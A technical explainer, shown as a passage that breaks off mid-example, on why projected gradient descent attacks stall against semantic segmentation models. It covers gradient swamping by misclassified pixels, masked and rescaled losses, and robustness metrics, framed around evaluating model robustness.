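# Why iterative adversarial attacks stall on dense prediction models as misclassified pixels accumulate

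## Iterative attacks on models that label every pixel

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the model's output wrong. In computer vision, the perturbation often shifts each colour value of an image by only a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. Most research on these perturbations concerns image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. Dense prediction models instead give an output for every pixel. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel a class such as road, sky or person, and optical flow estimation assigns each pixel a motion between two video frames. Both matter for self-driving vehicles, and segmentation also matters for medical imaging.

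Researchers usually test how well a model withstands such perturbations by attacking it with a method that changes the image in many small steps. On dense prediction models, these attacks often flip a large share of the pixels to wrong labels within a few steps, after which further steps achieve little, even though some pixels are still labelled correctly. There may be no allowed perturbation that flips the remaining pixels, or the attack may be failing to find one, in which case the robustness score overstates how robust the model is.

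### The PGD update

The attacker here has full access to the model, including its gradients, but can change the input only within a limit called the perturbation budget, ε. In the most common form, the ℓ∞ limit, no input value may move more than ε from where it started. With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale can end up anywhere between 92 and 108, and every other colour value in the image can also change by up to 8.

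Within the budget, the attacker tries to make the model's loss as large as possible. The loss is the number that training pushes down, low when the prediction agrees with the correct label and high when it does not. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as a universal test for attacks that rely on gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Each iteration applies the same update:

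xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL tells the attacker, for every input value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss L, given the correct label y. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and throws the magnitude away. The attack then moves every input value by the step size α in that direction. Finally the projection Π pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. (The name speaks of descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.)

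For example, a colour value might start at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 5 on the 0–255 scale, so it must stay between 92 and 108. If the gradient at this value is +0.003, its sign is +1 and the value moves to 105. The attacker recomputes the gradient on the changed image and gets +0.0002. The sign is again +1, so the value moves to 110, and the projection brings it back to 108. The second gradient was fifteen times weaker than the first, but the step before projection was still 5. Real attacks use smaller steps. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used a step of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, with ε = 8/255 and a random starting point within the budget.

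### One perturbation, many labels

An attack on a classifier has only one label to change, so the loss is a decent measure of its progress. As the loss rises, the probability of the correct class falls, and eventually another class overtakes it. On MNIST and CIFAR10, two sets of small images, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rose steadily during PGD and leveled off after a few iterations. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly.

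A segmentation attack has to flip at least 100,000 labels at once, by the count of Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. The image crops of 473 by 473 pixels on which they trained some of their models hold 223,729. And the attacker still has only one perturbation, which all of these pixels share. The usual adaptation of PGD averages the cross-entropy loss over the N pixels:

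L = (1/N) Σᵢ −log p_y,ᵢ

Here p_y,ᵢ is the true-class probability, which the model gives to the correct label of pixel i. Each input value now gets one sign, taken from the sum of the gradient contributions of every pixel it influences. Suppose three pixels contribute −0.2, −0.3 and +0.9 to the gradient at one input value. The sum is +0.4, so the attack raises the value, although lowering it would have worked better against two of the three pixels.

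*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) points out that segmentation models use neighbouring pixels and the wider scene to smooth or correct local predictions, so this context can counteract a perturbation that would otherwise change a pixel's predicted class.

Averaging does something else, which matters more for what follows. It cuts the tie between the loss and the number of wrong pixels. Picture an image with two pixels and two classes, so that a pixel is wrong once its true-class probability drops below one half. One pixel is already wrong, at 0.1, and the other is safely right, at 0.9. The average loss is 1.20. An attack could now go either of two ways:

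| Change | Wrong pixel | Right pixel | Average loss | Pixels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.20 | 1 of 2 |
| Push the wrong pixel further | 0.001 | 0.95 | 3.48 | 1 of 2 |
| Flip the right pixel | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.61 | 2 of 2 |

The change that nearly triples the loss causes no new misclassifications and makes the remaining correct pixel slightly harder to misclassify. Misclassifying that pixel, which would complete the attack, raises the loss by only a third. An attack that maximises the average loss will therefore make the first change whenever it is available.

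Gu and colleagues found the same problem in a real model, PSPNet, one of the segmentation models introduced below. They split the loss during an attack into the part from correct pixels and the part from wrong ones, and the wrong pixels supplied most of the total. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) makes the same point about PGD in general, which may keep raising the loss after some labels have flipped without changing any more of them. Most recently, *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small subset of pixels with extremely low true-class probabilities can dominate the average loss. The gradient is similarly biased towards pixels that are already wrong, though unlike the loss, it is bounded.

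### Datasets and models

Three datasets recur in this research. Pascal VOC consists of internet photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. Cityscapes has 5,000 finely labelled street images recorded from a moving car, and 19 classes that count towards the score (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). ADE20K covers varied everyday scenes, indoors and out, and its standard benchmark has 150 classes.

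The models come from four families. PSPNet pools image features at several scales, so each pixel's label can depend on the wider scene. DeepLabv3 takes in a wider area using dilated convolutions, filters that sample the image at spaced-out points. UPerNet merges coarse and fine features through a pyramid of layers. Segmenter uses a transformer, which relates every patch of the image to every other. Each model includes a "backbone", a network usually first trained to classify images.

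### Measuring the damage

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the model labels correctly. Gu and colleagues track MisRatio, the share of pixels it misclassifies. If 30% of the pixels are still right, MisRatio is 70%. They introduced it because the loss was no longer a reliable sign of progress.

The most common score in segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For a single class,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

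where TP counts the pixels of that class that the model labels correctly, FP the pixels it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN the pixels of the class that it misses. The mIoU is the plain average over classes, and researchers normally compute it from pixel counts over the whole test set rather than image by image. For both pixel accuracy and mIoU, a lower score under attack means a stronger attack.

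Accuracy and mIoU can rank attacks differently because accuracy is the share of pixels classified correctly, while mIoU averages a score over classes and gives each class equal weight. Suppose a test set has 90 road pixels and 10 bicycle pixels, all classified correctly before the attack. If one attack turns 20 road pixels into "bicycle", accuracy falls to 80% and mIoU to about 56%. If another turns all 10 bicycle pixels into "road", accuracy falls only to 90%, but the bicycle class scores zero and mIoU drops to 45%. The first attack is therefore stronger by accuracy but weaker by mIoU.

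Real models show the same gap between pixel accuracy and mIoU without any attack. On ADE20K, where walls and floors take up far more area than most objects, *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) reports almost equal pixel accuracy for two older networks, 71.3% for FCN-8s and 71.0% for SegNet, but mIoU of 29.4% and 21.6%. Two attacks can even rank in opposite orders on the two metrics. Croce and colleagues ran two attacks at ε = 8/255 on the same UPerNet, with losses that differed only in that one gave extra weight to rare classes. The unweighted attack left 74.0% accuracy and 40.6% mIoU, while the weighted one left 77.4% and 38.4%. A claim that one attack beats another therefore needs to name the metric, and a few small regions that are still labeled correctly can keep mIoU up after accuracy has collapsed.

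Optical flow has no such scores, since a predicted motion is never simply right or wrong. Agnihotri and colleagues instead use the end-point error, which is the distance between two motion vectors. In their targeted attacks, which try to make the model predict zero motion everywhere, PGD reached the target in parts of the image and barely changed the prediction in others. This looks much like the pattern in segmentation, although optical flow has no misclassified pixels to count.

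### What a plateau is and what it could mean

A plateau is a stretch of an attack in which further iterations barely add misclassified pixels. The mIoU scores that Gu and colleagues report for three PSPNet models under PGD include examples with and without a plateau. Two of the three models were adversarially trained, meaning they learned from attacked images.

| Dataset and training | No attack | 10 iterations | 20 | 40 | 100 |
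|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, standard | 76.64 | 5.21 | 4.09 | 3.64 | 3.37 |
| VOC, adversarial (7-step attacks) | 74.99 | 21.79 | 19.39 | 17.99 | 16.97 |
| Cityscapes, adversarial (3-step attacks) | 71.28 | 28.79 | 17.3 | 9.29 | 3.95 |

The model in the middle row loses 53 points in the first ten iterations and fewer than five in the next ninety, so its score plateaus at a fairly high level. The Cityscapes model's score keeps falling over the same range, and stopping after ten iterations would have given a figure seven times too high.

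The definition is based on wrong pixels rather than the loss because the loss may keep rising during a stall. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) flags an attack as unfinished if its best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range over the last ten iterations, and recommends more iterations or a larger step. On a segmentation model, an attack that keeps raising the loss on pixels that are already misclassified would trigger this flag, but more iterations of the same kind might not cause any more pixels to be misclassified.

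The count of misclassified pixels can also stay flat while many pixels change labels. *SegPAR* (2026), which describes an attack that uses only the predicted labels and changes few pixels, sorts pixels between steps into those that stay wrong, those that become wrong, those that switch from one wrong class to another, and those that return to their correct label (reversion). If 500 pixels become wrong and 500 revert, the total stays the same.

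An attack can level off for three broad reasons: the loss steers it in the wrong direction, the search is stuck, or the model is actually robust.

If the loss causes the stall, the attack follows the gradient, but the gradient gives more weight to changes that add no wrong pixels, as in the two-pixel example. More iterations would help slowly or not at all, and the attack would need a different loss.

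An attack can also get stuck when a better perturbation exists within the budget, perhaps because the step size is badly chosen or the search has settled in a flat region. Croce and colleagues saw runs stall in this way with every loss they used. When they raised ε, accuracy eventually fell to zero, so they concluded that the gradients carried usable information. Remedies for this kind of stall change the search, for instance by adapting the step size.

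Real resistance means that no perturbation within ε would flip the pixels that are still correctly classified. It is the hardest of the three to establish, because an attacker observes only a failure to find such a perturbation. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off much lower on adversarially trained classifiers than on ordinary ones, from every random start they tried. That fits real resistance, but only for models that give each image one label, where the loss is a fair measure of the attack's progress.

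To help find out why an attack failed, Pintor and colleagues suggest running it again with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Wrong predictions certainly exist under those conditions, so an attack that still fails must be defective. If it succeeds, the worst faults are ruled out, but it remains unclear whether the search got stuck at the original ε or the model resisted the attack. They also warn that a model isn't proven robust when an attack passes all their checks, since a stronger attack may succeed. Several causes of failure can also act at once on different pixels of the same image.

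### The early belief in natural robustness

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017), the first large study of the subject, tested eight architectures on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. It recommended networks such as DeepLab v2, which processes the image at several scales, for safety-critical use because of their "inherent robustness". Its iterative attacks were short by later standards. At a budget of 8 brightness levels, the rule used to set the number of iterations gave ten, each changing a pixel value by one level, and a value needs eight of those just to reach the edge of its allowed range.

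Matyasko and colleagues later wrote that early PGD attacks created a "mistaken belief" that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. That would be too strong as a description of the paper by Arnab and colleagues, who compared segmentation models with one another and not with classifiers. Their strongest attack at that budget cut even the multiscale DeepLab v2 to about a fifth of its normal IoU.

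They also found one case of false robustness. Networks that ended in a conditional random field, a component that encourages similar nearby pixels to share a label, held up noticeably better against untargeted attacks. This was because the component made the predictions extremely confident, which shrank the loss and left the attack with little gradient to follow. Computing the perturbation on the same network without the component and then applying it to the full model worked better than attacking the full model directly.

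## What happens to the gradient as pixels are misclassified

A PGD step depends on the loss only through its gradient, so misclassified pixels can hinder an attack only through their contribution to that gradient. With cross-entropy loss, pixels that the model already misclassifies contribute most, and pixels that it classifies correctly with high confidence contribute almost nothing.

### The gradient at a pixel's logits

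A segmentation model with K classes gives each pixel K logits, u₁ to u_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_k = exp(u_k) / Σⱼ exp(u_j). For a pixel with correct label y, the cross-entropy is

L = −log p_y = −u_y + log Σⱼ exp(u_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to u_k is exp(u_k) / Σⱼ exp(u_j), which equals p_k. The derivative of the first term is −1 when k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The gradient at the logits is therefore p minus the one-hot label, which is 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

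Consider a pixel with three classes and probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where the first class is correct. Its gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so an attack that follows it lowers the correct logit and raises the other two. If the pixel is then misclassified with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, its gradient becomes (−0.95, 0.9, 0.05). This gradient changes each logit in the same direction as before but is 3.5 times as long, even though the pixel is already misclassified and changing it further doesn't help the attack.

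The squared length of the gradient is

‖∇L‖² = (1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k², summed over the wrong classes

The wrong classes share a total probability of 1 − p_y. The sum of their squares is smallest when they share it equally, which gives (1 − p_y)²/(K − 1). It also cannot exceed 1 − p_y, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. From these two facts, Croce and colleagues derive the bounds

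K/(K−1) · (1 − p_y)² ≤ ‖∇L‖² ≤ (1 − p_y)² + 1 − p_y

Both bounds fall to zero as p_y approaches 1 and rise steadily as p_y approaches 0. The gradient's length never exceeds √2, although the loss is unbounded. If a wrong pixel's true-class probability drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but its gradient grows by only about 1%, provided the wrong classes keep their relative shares. Wrong pixels therefore dominate because their gradients stay near the maximum while those of confident correct pixels shrink.

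A pixel's gradient changes gradually as the pixel becomes misclassified. With 21 classes, a pixel can be correct at p_y = 0.3, and its gradient is then about 70% as strong as that of a badly wrong pixel. Only pixels that the model gets right with high confidence lose influence.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack on 10,000 pixels has already flipped 9,000 of them. The model has 21 classes, as on Pascal VOC. The wrong pixels have a true-class probability of 0.01 and the correct ones 0.95. The bounds give:

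| | Wrong pixels | Correct pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| True-class probability | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Gradient length per pixel | 1.014 to 1.404 | 0.051 to 0.229 |
| Summed gradient lengths | 9,130 to 12,632 | 51 to 229 |

The correct pixels make up a tenth of the image but supply between 0.4% and 2.4% of the summed gradient lengths. The true range is narrower because the upper bound is loose for confident pixels. The squares of the wrong-class probabilities sum to at most (1 − p_y)², reached when a single wrong class holds all the remaining probability. A correct pixel with p_y = 0.95 therefore has a gradient length of at most 0.071, which lowers the maximum share to 0.8%.

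The imbalance grows as the attack succeeds. With the same two probabilities and the tighter bound, the correct pixels' share changes as follows:

| Pixels already wrong | Share of summed gradient lengths from correct pixels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% to 39% |
| 50% | 3.5% to 6.5% |
| 90% | 0.4% to 0.8% |
| 99% | 0.04% to 0.07% |

Early in the attack, the pixels that are still correctly classified contribute a fair share of the gradient. When few of them are left, their share is tiny. This fits the usual course of these attacks, which progress quickly at first and then stall. In a real attack the probabilities would also change along the way, so the table shows a tendency rather than a forecast.

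The calculation leaves out two things. It stops at the logits, but the attack changes the image. Croce and colleagues write the full gradient as a sum over pixels and classes:

∇ₓL = Σₐ Σ_k (∂L/∂u_ak) · ∇ₓu_ak

Here a indexes the pixels. The first factor is the gradient derived above, and the second is the sensitivity of each logit to changes in the image. The imbalance would shrink if a correctly classified pixel's logits were much more sensitive than a misclassified pixel's, but they would have to be 14 to 27 times as sensitive to remove it in this example.

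The other omission is cancellation. Adding up lengths is accurate only if all the contributions point the same way, but at any one input value, some wrong pixels push up and others push down. In an extreme case, the 9,000 wrong pixels would push in random directions while the 1,000 correct pixels all pushed the same way. If the lengths are treated as contributions to a single input value, the wrong pixels would typically sum to about 96 to 133, and the correct ones to 51 to 71. The correct pixels would then determine the direction at many input values. Real images probably lie somewhere between this case and the one in the table.

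Gu and colleagues found that misclassified pixels supplied most of the loss on PSPNet, but this does not settle the matter either, because pixels' share of the loss can differ from their share of the gradient. In the worked example, the correctly classified pixels account for only 0.12% of the loss, less than their share of the gradient.

### Four effects that share a name

Researchers often blame a stalled attack on a "vanishing" gradient, a term that covers at least four effects with different remedies.

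When the model is confident and correct, every entry of p minus the one-hot label is close to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe this for image classifiers, where it can weaken an attack from the first step. A segmentation model usually has some pixels in this state and others that are far less certain, so the total gradient is seldom small.

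The worked example shows swamping, in which the total gradient stays large but the useful part is too small a share of it to steer the attack. Matyasko and colleagues write that the cross-entropy gradient "saturates" on misclassified pixels, which here means that it levels off near its greatest strength. Elsewhere in the literature, "saturated" describes the opposite condition, in which a network's gradients have shrunk to almost nothing.

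Researchers introduced the Jensen-Shannon and Tsallis losses to counter swamping. The gradients of these losses go to zero on pixels the model misclassifies with high confidence, so correctly classified pixels have more influence.

Ordinary cross-entropy behaves similarly in a targeted attack, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and tries to raise its probability. The gradient is then p minus a one-hot vector for the target class, and it goes to zero once the model confidently predicts the target. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) proves this for classifiers and treats it as a limitation, because the attack can't make the wrong prediction any more confident. On a segmentation model it should be an advantage, because pixels that have reached the target stop contributing to the gradient and those furthest from it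 contribute most. Pixels that are already misclassified therefore swamp the gradient mainly in untargeted attacks, which only push pixels away from the correct label.

A gradient can also be so small that the computer stores it as exactly zero. Brendel and Bethge (2017) showed in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* that this can make a defence look stronger than it is. They reproduced a proposed defence that drove a small network's internal units to the extremes of their range. A one-step attack using the sign of the gradient left the network's accuracy at 96.6%, compared with 97.2% on clean images. But more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and for 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so the attack did not change those images.

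Brendel and Bethge then made the units' response less steep, computed the gradient on this softened network, and tested the resulting images on the original network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. Arnab and colleagues used much the same workaround for the conditional random field.

Averaging the loss over pixels can make gradient entries more likely to round to zero. The smallest positive number in 16-bit arithmetic is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a correct pixel has a gradient entry of 0.005, dividing by the 223,729 pixels of a 473 by 473 crop gives 2 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero. Summing the losses instead would avoid this without changing the direction of the attack. In the more common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is around 10⁻⁴⁵, so averaging makes little difference.

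### What taking the sign can and cannot fix

Because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a gradient that is weak everywhere still produces a full step. But PGD takes the sign after adding up the pixels' contributions, so the imbalance between them remains. Suppose that at one input value the wrong pixels contribute +0.8 and the correct pixels −0.02. The sum is +0.78, so the attack raises the value, although lowering it would help flip the pixels that are still correct. Scaling both contributions by the same positive factor doesn't change the sign. To reverse the step, the attack would have to reweight one group relative to the other before adding them. A tiny contribution can still decide the sign, but only at input values where the larger ones cancel.

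Taking the sign doesn't help with rounding either, because a gradient value rounded to zero has a sign of zero. Discarding the magnitudes can also slow the attack. When Ozbulak and colleagues compared attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and held the total perturbation equal, the sign-based attack needed more iterations than the alternatives.

An attack can also stall while its gradient is still large. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that after only a few iterations, a model's activations and gradients become very similar from one iteration to the next. If the gradient for an input value keeps the same sign, that value soon reaches the edge of its allowed range. At ε = 8/255 and a step size of 0.01, it can cross the whole range in seven steps, and the projection then undoes every further step in that direction.

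Swamping, where misclassified pixels dominate the gradient, would make the stall worse on a segmentation model. If these pixels determine the gradient's signs early in the attack, much of the perturbation reaches the limit of its budget in directions that increase their loss. Further iterations then change little, even though the gradient has not vanished.

### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying all of a model's logits by the same positive number never changes a predicted label, since the largest logit stays the largest. It does change the probabilities, and with them the cross-entropy gradient. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, work through the case of two classes. If the correct class leads by d, then

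1 − p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(d))

When the correct class's logit leads by 12, the cross-entropy gradient is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is still large enough for the sign step to work. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the lead to 120 and shrinks the gradient to about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which a 32-bit float rounds to zero. The same perturbations still fool the model, but PGD with cross-entropy can no longer find them.

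Croce and Hein divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD at each setting, on 1,000 test images with ε = 0.031. At the original scale, almost every gradient entry was zero on the correctly classified images, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made it effective. Xu and colleagues found a similar dependence on scale when they multiplied the logits of an adversarially trained classifier by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. To remove this dependence, they built an attack based on the angles between the model's features and its class weights, which rescaling does not change.

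Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the scale automatically in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Their loss divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest, then multiplies them by a factor chosen to keep the worst-case rounding error small. The gap is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. They analyse the error separately for attacks that have succeeded and attacks that have not. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy and three alternatives.

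All of these experiments used classifiers, where rescaling mainly fixes numerical problems. On a segmentation model, it would also change the pixels' relative weights in the gradient. In the earlier example of a correct pixel at 0.95 and a wrong one at 0.01, now with only two classes, the wrong pixel's gradient is about 20 times as strong as the correct one's before rescaling. Dividing the logits by ten raises the correct pixel's 1 − p_y from 0.05 to 0.43 and lowers the wrong pixel's from 0.99 to 0.61, so the ratio drops to about 1.4.

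Dividing the logits to counter swamping has a drawback when there are many classes. It flattens the probabilities, so the gradient raises the logits of all the wrong classes about equally instead of concentrating on the class closest to overtaking the correct label.

If an attack on a segmentation model gets stronger after rescaling, the original problem could have been either rounding or swamping. Counting the gradient entries that are exactly zero, as Croce and Hein did, would help tell them apart.

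### Loss curves along an attack

The loss curve alone may not show why an attack stopped. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether such curves can at least distinguish strong classifiers from weak ones. Durgule trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Durgule then recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps on 3,000 correctly classified images per model.

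In all three models, the loss rose and then levelled off. The two adversarially trained models ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but under attack at ε = 0.2 one had an accuracy of 8.35% and the other 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is not a reliable guide to robustness.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two models are almost equally robust, with accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves are expected. The large gap in accuracy appears only at ε = 0.2, for which the study doesn't show the curves. Also at ε = 0.1, the step at which each image was first misclassified separated the models more clearly than the average loss did.

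In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss levelled off even though each input had only one label, so swamping could not have been the cause. A flat loss curve on a segmentation model is therefore not evidence of swamping by itself. To test for swamping, a researcher would have to compare the gradient from correctly classified pixels with the gradient from misclassified ones at the input, where the attack acts.

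### Separate and shared perturbations

Researchers usually attack classifiers in batches of many images, and some images are misclassified long before others. These do not slow the attack on the rest, because each image has its own perturbation. If δᵢ is the perturbation of image i, the batch loss is the average of L(xᵢ + δᵢ), and its gradient with respect to δ₁ depends only on the first term. Averaging over the batch shrinks the gradient, but taking the sign removes that factor. This argument assumes that the model processes each image independently, which it may not do if it normalises its activations using statistics from the whole batch. The same argument applies to a batch of images in segmentation, where pixels interfere with one another only within the same image.

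A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that the attacker adds to every image, so its gradient is a sum over all the images, much as the gradient for one segmentation image is a sum over its pixels. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) ran into the same difficulty in *Universal Adversarial Training*. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a perturbation could in principle drive the average loss to infinity by fooling a single image. They capped each image's loss at β, which removes an image from the gradient once its loss passes the cap. On Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, the attack worked better with β = 9 than with no cap.

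A cap of 9 is quite mild, since an image reaches it only when its true-class probability falls below about 0.00012. A misclassified image with a true-class probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 and keeps its full influence, so this cap would not have changed the worked example above. The cap still helped in those attacks, which suggests that many of the images were wrong by an extreme margin.

Later work on universal perturbations reduces a sample's influence earlier or more gradually. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) describes an attack without access to gradients, in which an image stops affecting the loss once the model misclassifies it by a set margin. The stated purpose is to save effort for the harder images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) instead gives each sample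 less weight the more the perturbation changes the model's output on it.

*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses "gradient vanishing" for a different problem, in which successive steps of a universal perturbation attack cancel out. The attack computes each step from a small random batch of images, and the gradient can differ a lot from one batch to the next. In the paper's example, one gradient entry is −0.01 for one batch and 1.00 for the next. Taking the sign each time gives −1 and then +1, so the two steps cancel, although the gradients add up to 0.99.

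To address this, they add up the gradients from several batches before taking the sign. Across five ImageNet classifiers, this changed the predicted label of 95.93% of images on average, against 94.88% for the best earlier method. The method addresses noise from sampling batches, not a gradient dominated by images that are already misclassified. An attack on a single segmentation image has no such noise, because every gradient includes every pixel. Adding up gradients from several steps would not correct a bias that they all share.

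Pixels within an image are only partly comparable to images under a universal perturbation, because the whole perturbation is added to every image, whereas a pixel's label often depends mostly on nearby input values. A correct pixel far from any wrong ones may therefore still determine the gradient signs around it, though wrong pixels can easily outweigh a correct one among them. Distance should make less difference in models such as PSPNet, which use the wider scene for every label.

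## Whether an attack should ignore pixels that are already wrong

If misclassified pixels dominate the gradient, the simplest remedy is to mask them out of the loss, so that every step targets the pixels that are still correct. But all the pixels share one perturbation, so a step that flips a correct pixel can also return a wrong one to its correct label, and masking doesn't prevent this. The disagreement over masking is mostly about how often pixels revert and how much this weakens the attack.

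### Masked losses

The idea of ignoring pixels that are already wrong predates the diagnosis of swamping. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). DAG first assigns each class a random wrong class as its target, so it might try to change all the dog pixels in an image to train. A pixel's loss is the logit of its correct class minus the logit of the target class, and the attack tries to lower it.

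At each iteration, DAG adds up the gradients of only the pixels that still have their correct label, which Xie and colleagues call the active set. It rescales the sum so that the largest change to any colour value is half a brightness level, then adds it to the image. The attack ends when the active set is empty or after 200 iterations. DAG has no perturbation budget, although the perturbations in their experiments were small.

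On two early segmentation networks, DAG needed 32 and 54 iterations on average, and fewer than 1% of images still had active pixels at the iteration limit. The mIoU of the stronger network fell from 65.49% to 4.09%. The remaining 4.09% may come from background pixels, which DAG did not attack, rather than from failed attacks. A model with an IoU of 86% on background and zero on all 20 object classes would have an mIoU of 4.1%.

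Xie and colleagues justified the active set as a way to save computation. They needed it less to prevent swamping, because their loss gives every pixel equal weight at the logits. The gradient of a difference between two logits is +1 at one and −1 at the other, however confident the model is. If 9,000 of 10,000 pixels were wrong and DAG kept them all, the wrong pixels would contribute 90% of the summed gradient lengths, compared with over 99% under cross-entropy in the earlier example.

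Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) later compared DAG with ordinary PGD in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, measuring the smallest perturbation each attack needed to flip 99% of an image's pixels. On a DeepLabV3+ model for Cityscapes, DAG needed a median of 6.3 brightness levels. PGD with cross-entropy failed on at least half of the images at every budget up to 255 levels. A budget of 255 lets the attacker change the image into any other, so a successful perturbation must exist and PGD failed to find it.

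The mask does not account for all of the improvement. With a loss based on differences between logits and no mask, PGD needed a median of 17.75 levels on the same model, so changing the loss alone was enough for it to succeed on most images. DAG also differs from PGD in how it takes its steps.

Rony and colleagues describe DAG as a greedy algorithm and note that it makes no effort to keep the perturbation small. Their own attack, ALMA prox, needed a median perturbation of only 0.24 levels. It keeps wrong pixels in the objective, but the slope of the penalty becomes gentler as a pixel moves further past the decision boundary, where its label changes. ALMA prox uses a mask to drop the pixels that are hardest to flip, rather than those that are already wrong. It gradually drops up to 1% of the pixels, because its target is to flip 99% and trying to flip the last few could make the perturbation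 larger.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) gave the reason for masking that later work would adopt. Its attacks were targeted, each trying to make the model output a complete false segmentation. The paper observed that the gradients of different pixels can point in opposite directions, and that cross-entropy keeps rewarding the attack for increasing the model's confidence on pixels already predicted as their target label, which can work against the pixels that aren't. It therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the model predicted its target label with a confidence above 0.75.

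In a targeted attack, as the previous section explained, a pixel's gradient already shrinks as the pixel approaches its target. The threshold still matters because the small gradients of many such pixels can add up. Suppose that, in a two-class model, 9,000 pixels have reached their target with a confidence of 0.9, while 1,000 still give it a probability of only 0.1. Each finished pixel's gradient is one ninth as large as an unfinished pixel's, so the two groups contribute equally to the sum of gradient lengths. If the finished pixels are removed, the whole gradient comes from the unfinished ones.

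The threshold also provides a safety margin. If the model's confidence in a pixel's target label falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the pixel returns to the loss while it still has that label, so the attack can raise the confidence again before the label changes. Metzen and colleagues used 0.75 throughout and did not compare it with other values.

Masked cross-entropy has no such margin. Croce and colleagues define it for a pixel with logits u and correct label y as

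L_MCE = 1[argmax_k u_k = y] · (−log p_y)

The bracket equals 1 while the correct class has the largest logit and 0 otherwise. A pixel stops contributing to the loss when its prediction becomes wrong and contributes again if the prediction becomes correct. In the example with 9,000 wrong pixels, the 1,000 correct pixels' share of the summed gradient lengths would rise from under 1% to 100%.

Among the correct pixels, however, the weights remain uneven. With 21 classes, a correct pixel with a true-class probability of 0.3 has a gradient at least ten times as strong as one at 0.95. The attack therefore concentrates on the pixels closest to flipping, which is efficient while such pixels remain. Unlike in DAG, the pixels classified most confidently still contribute little to the gradient.

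The masked loss also drops when the attack succeeds, which makes it a poor measure of progress. In a two-class model, a pixel's loss climbs to about 0.69 as the pixel approaches the decision boundary, then falls to zero as it crosses. APGD shrinks its step when the loss stops improving, so with the masked loss it could shrink the step even while the attack is succeeding. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when computing the gradient. The step size still depends on ordinary cross-entropy, although that loss is a poor guide to the number of wrong pixels.

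### How ignored pixels revert

A small example shows how masking can go wrong. A two-class model labels two pixels, A and B, and an attack controls two input values. A pixel's lead is the logit of its correct class minus the logit of the other class, so the pixel is misclassified when its lead is negative. Raising the first input value by one step lowers A's lead by 2 and raises B's by 1. Raising the second by one step lowers B's lead by 2 and raises A's by 1.

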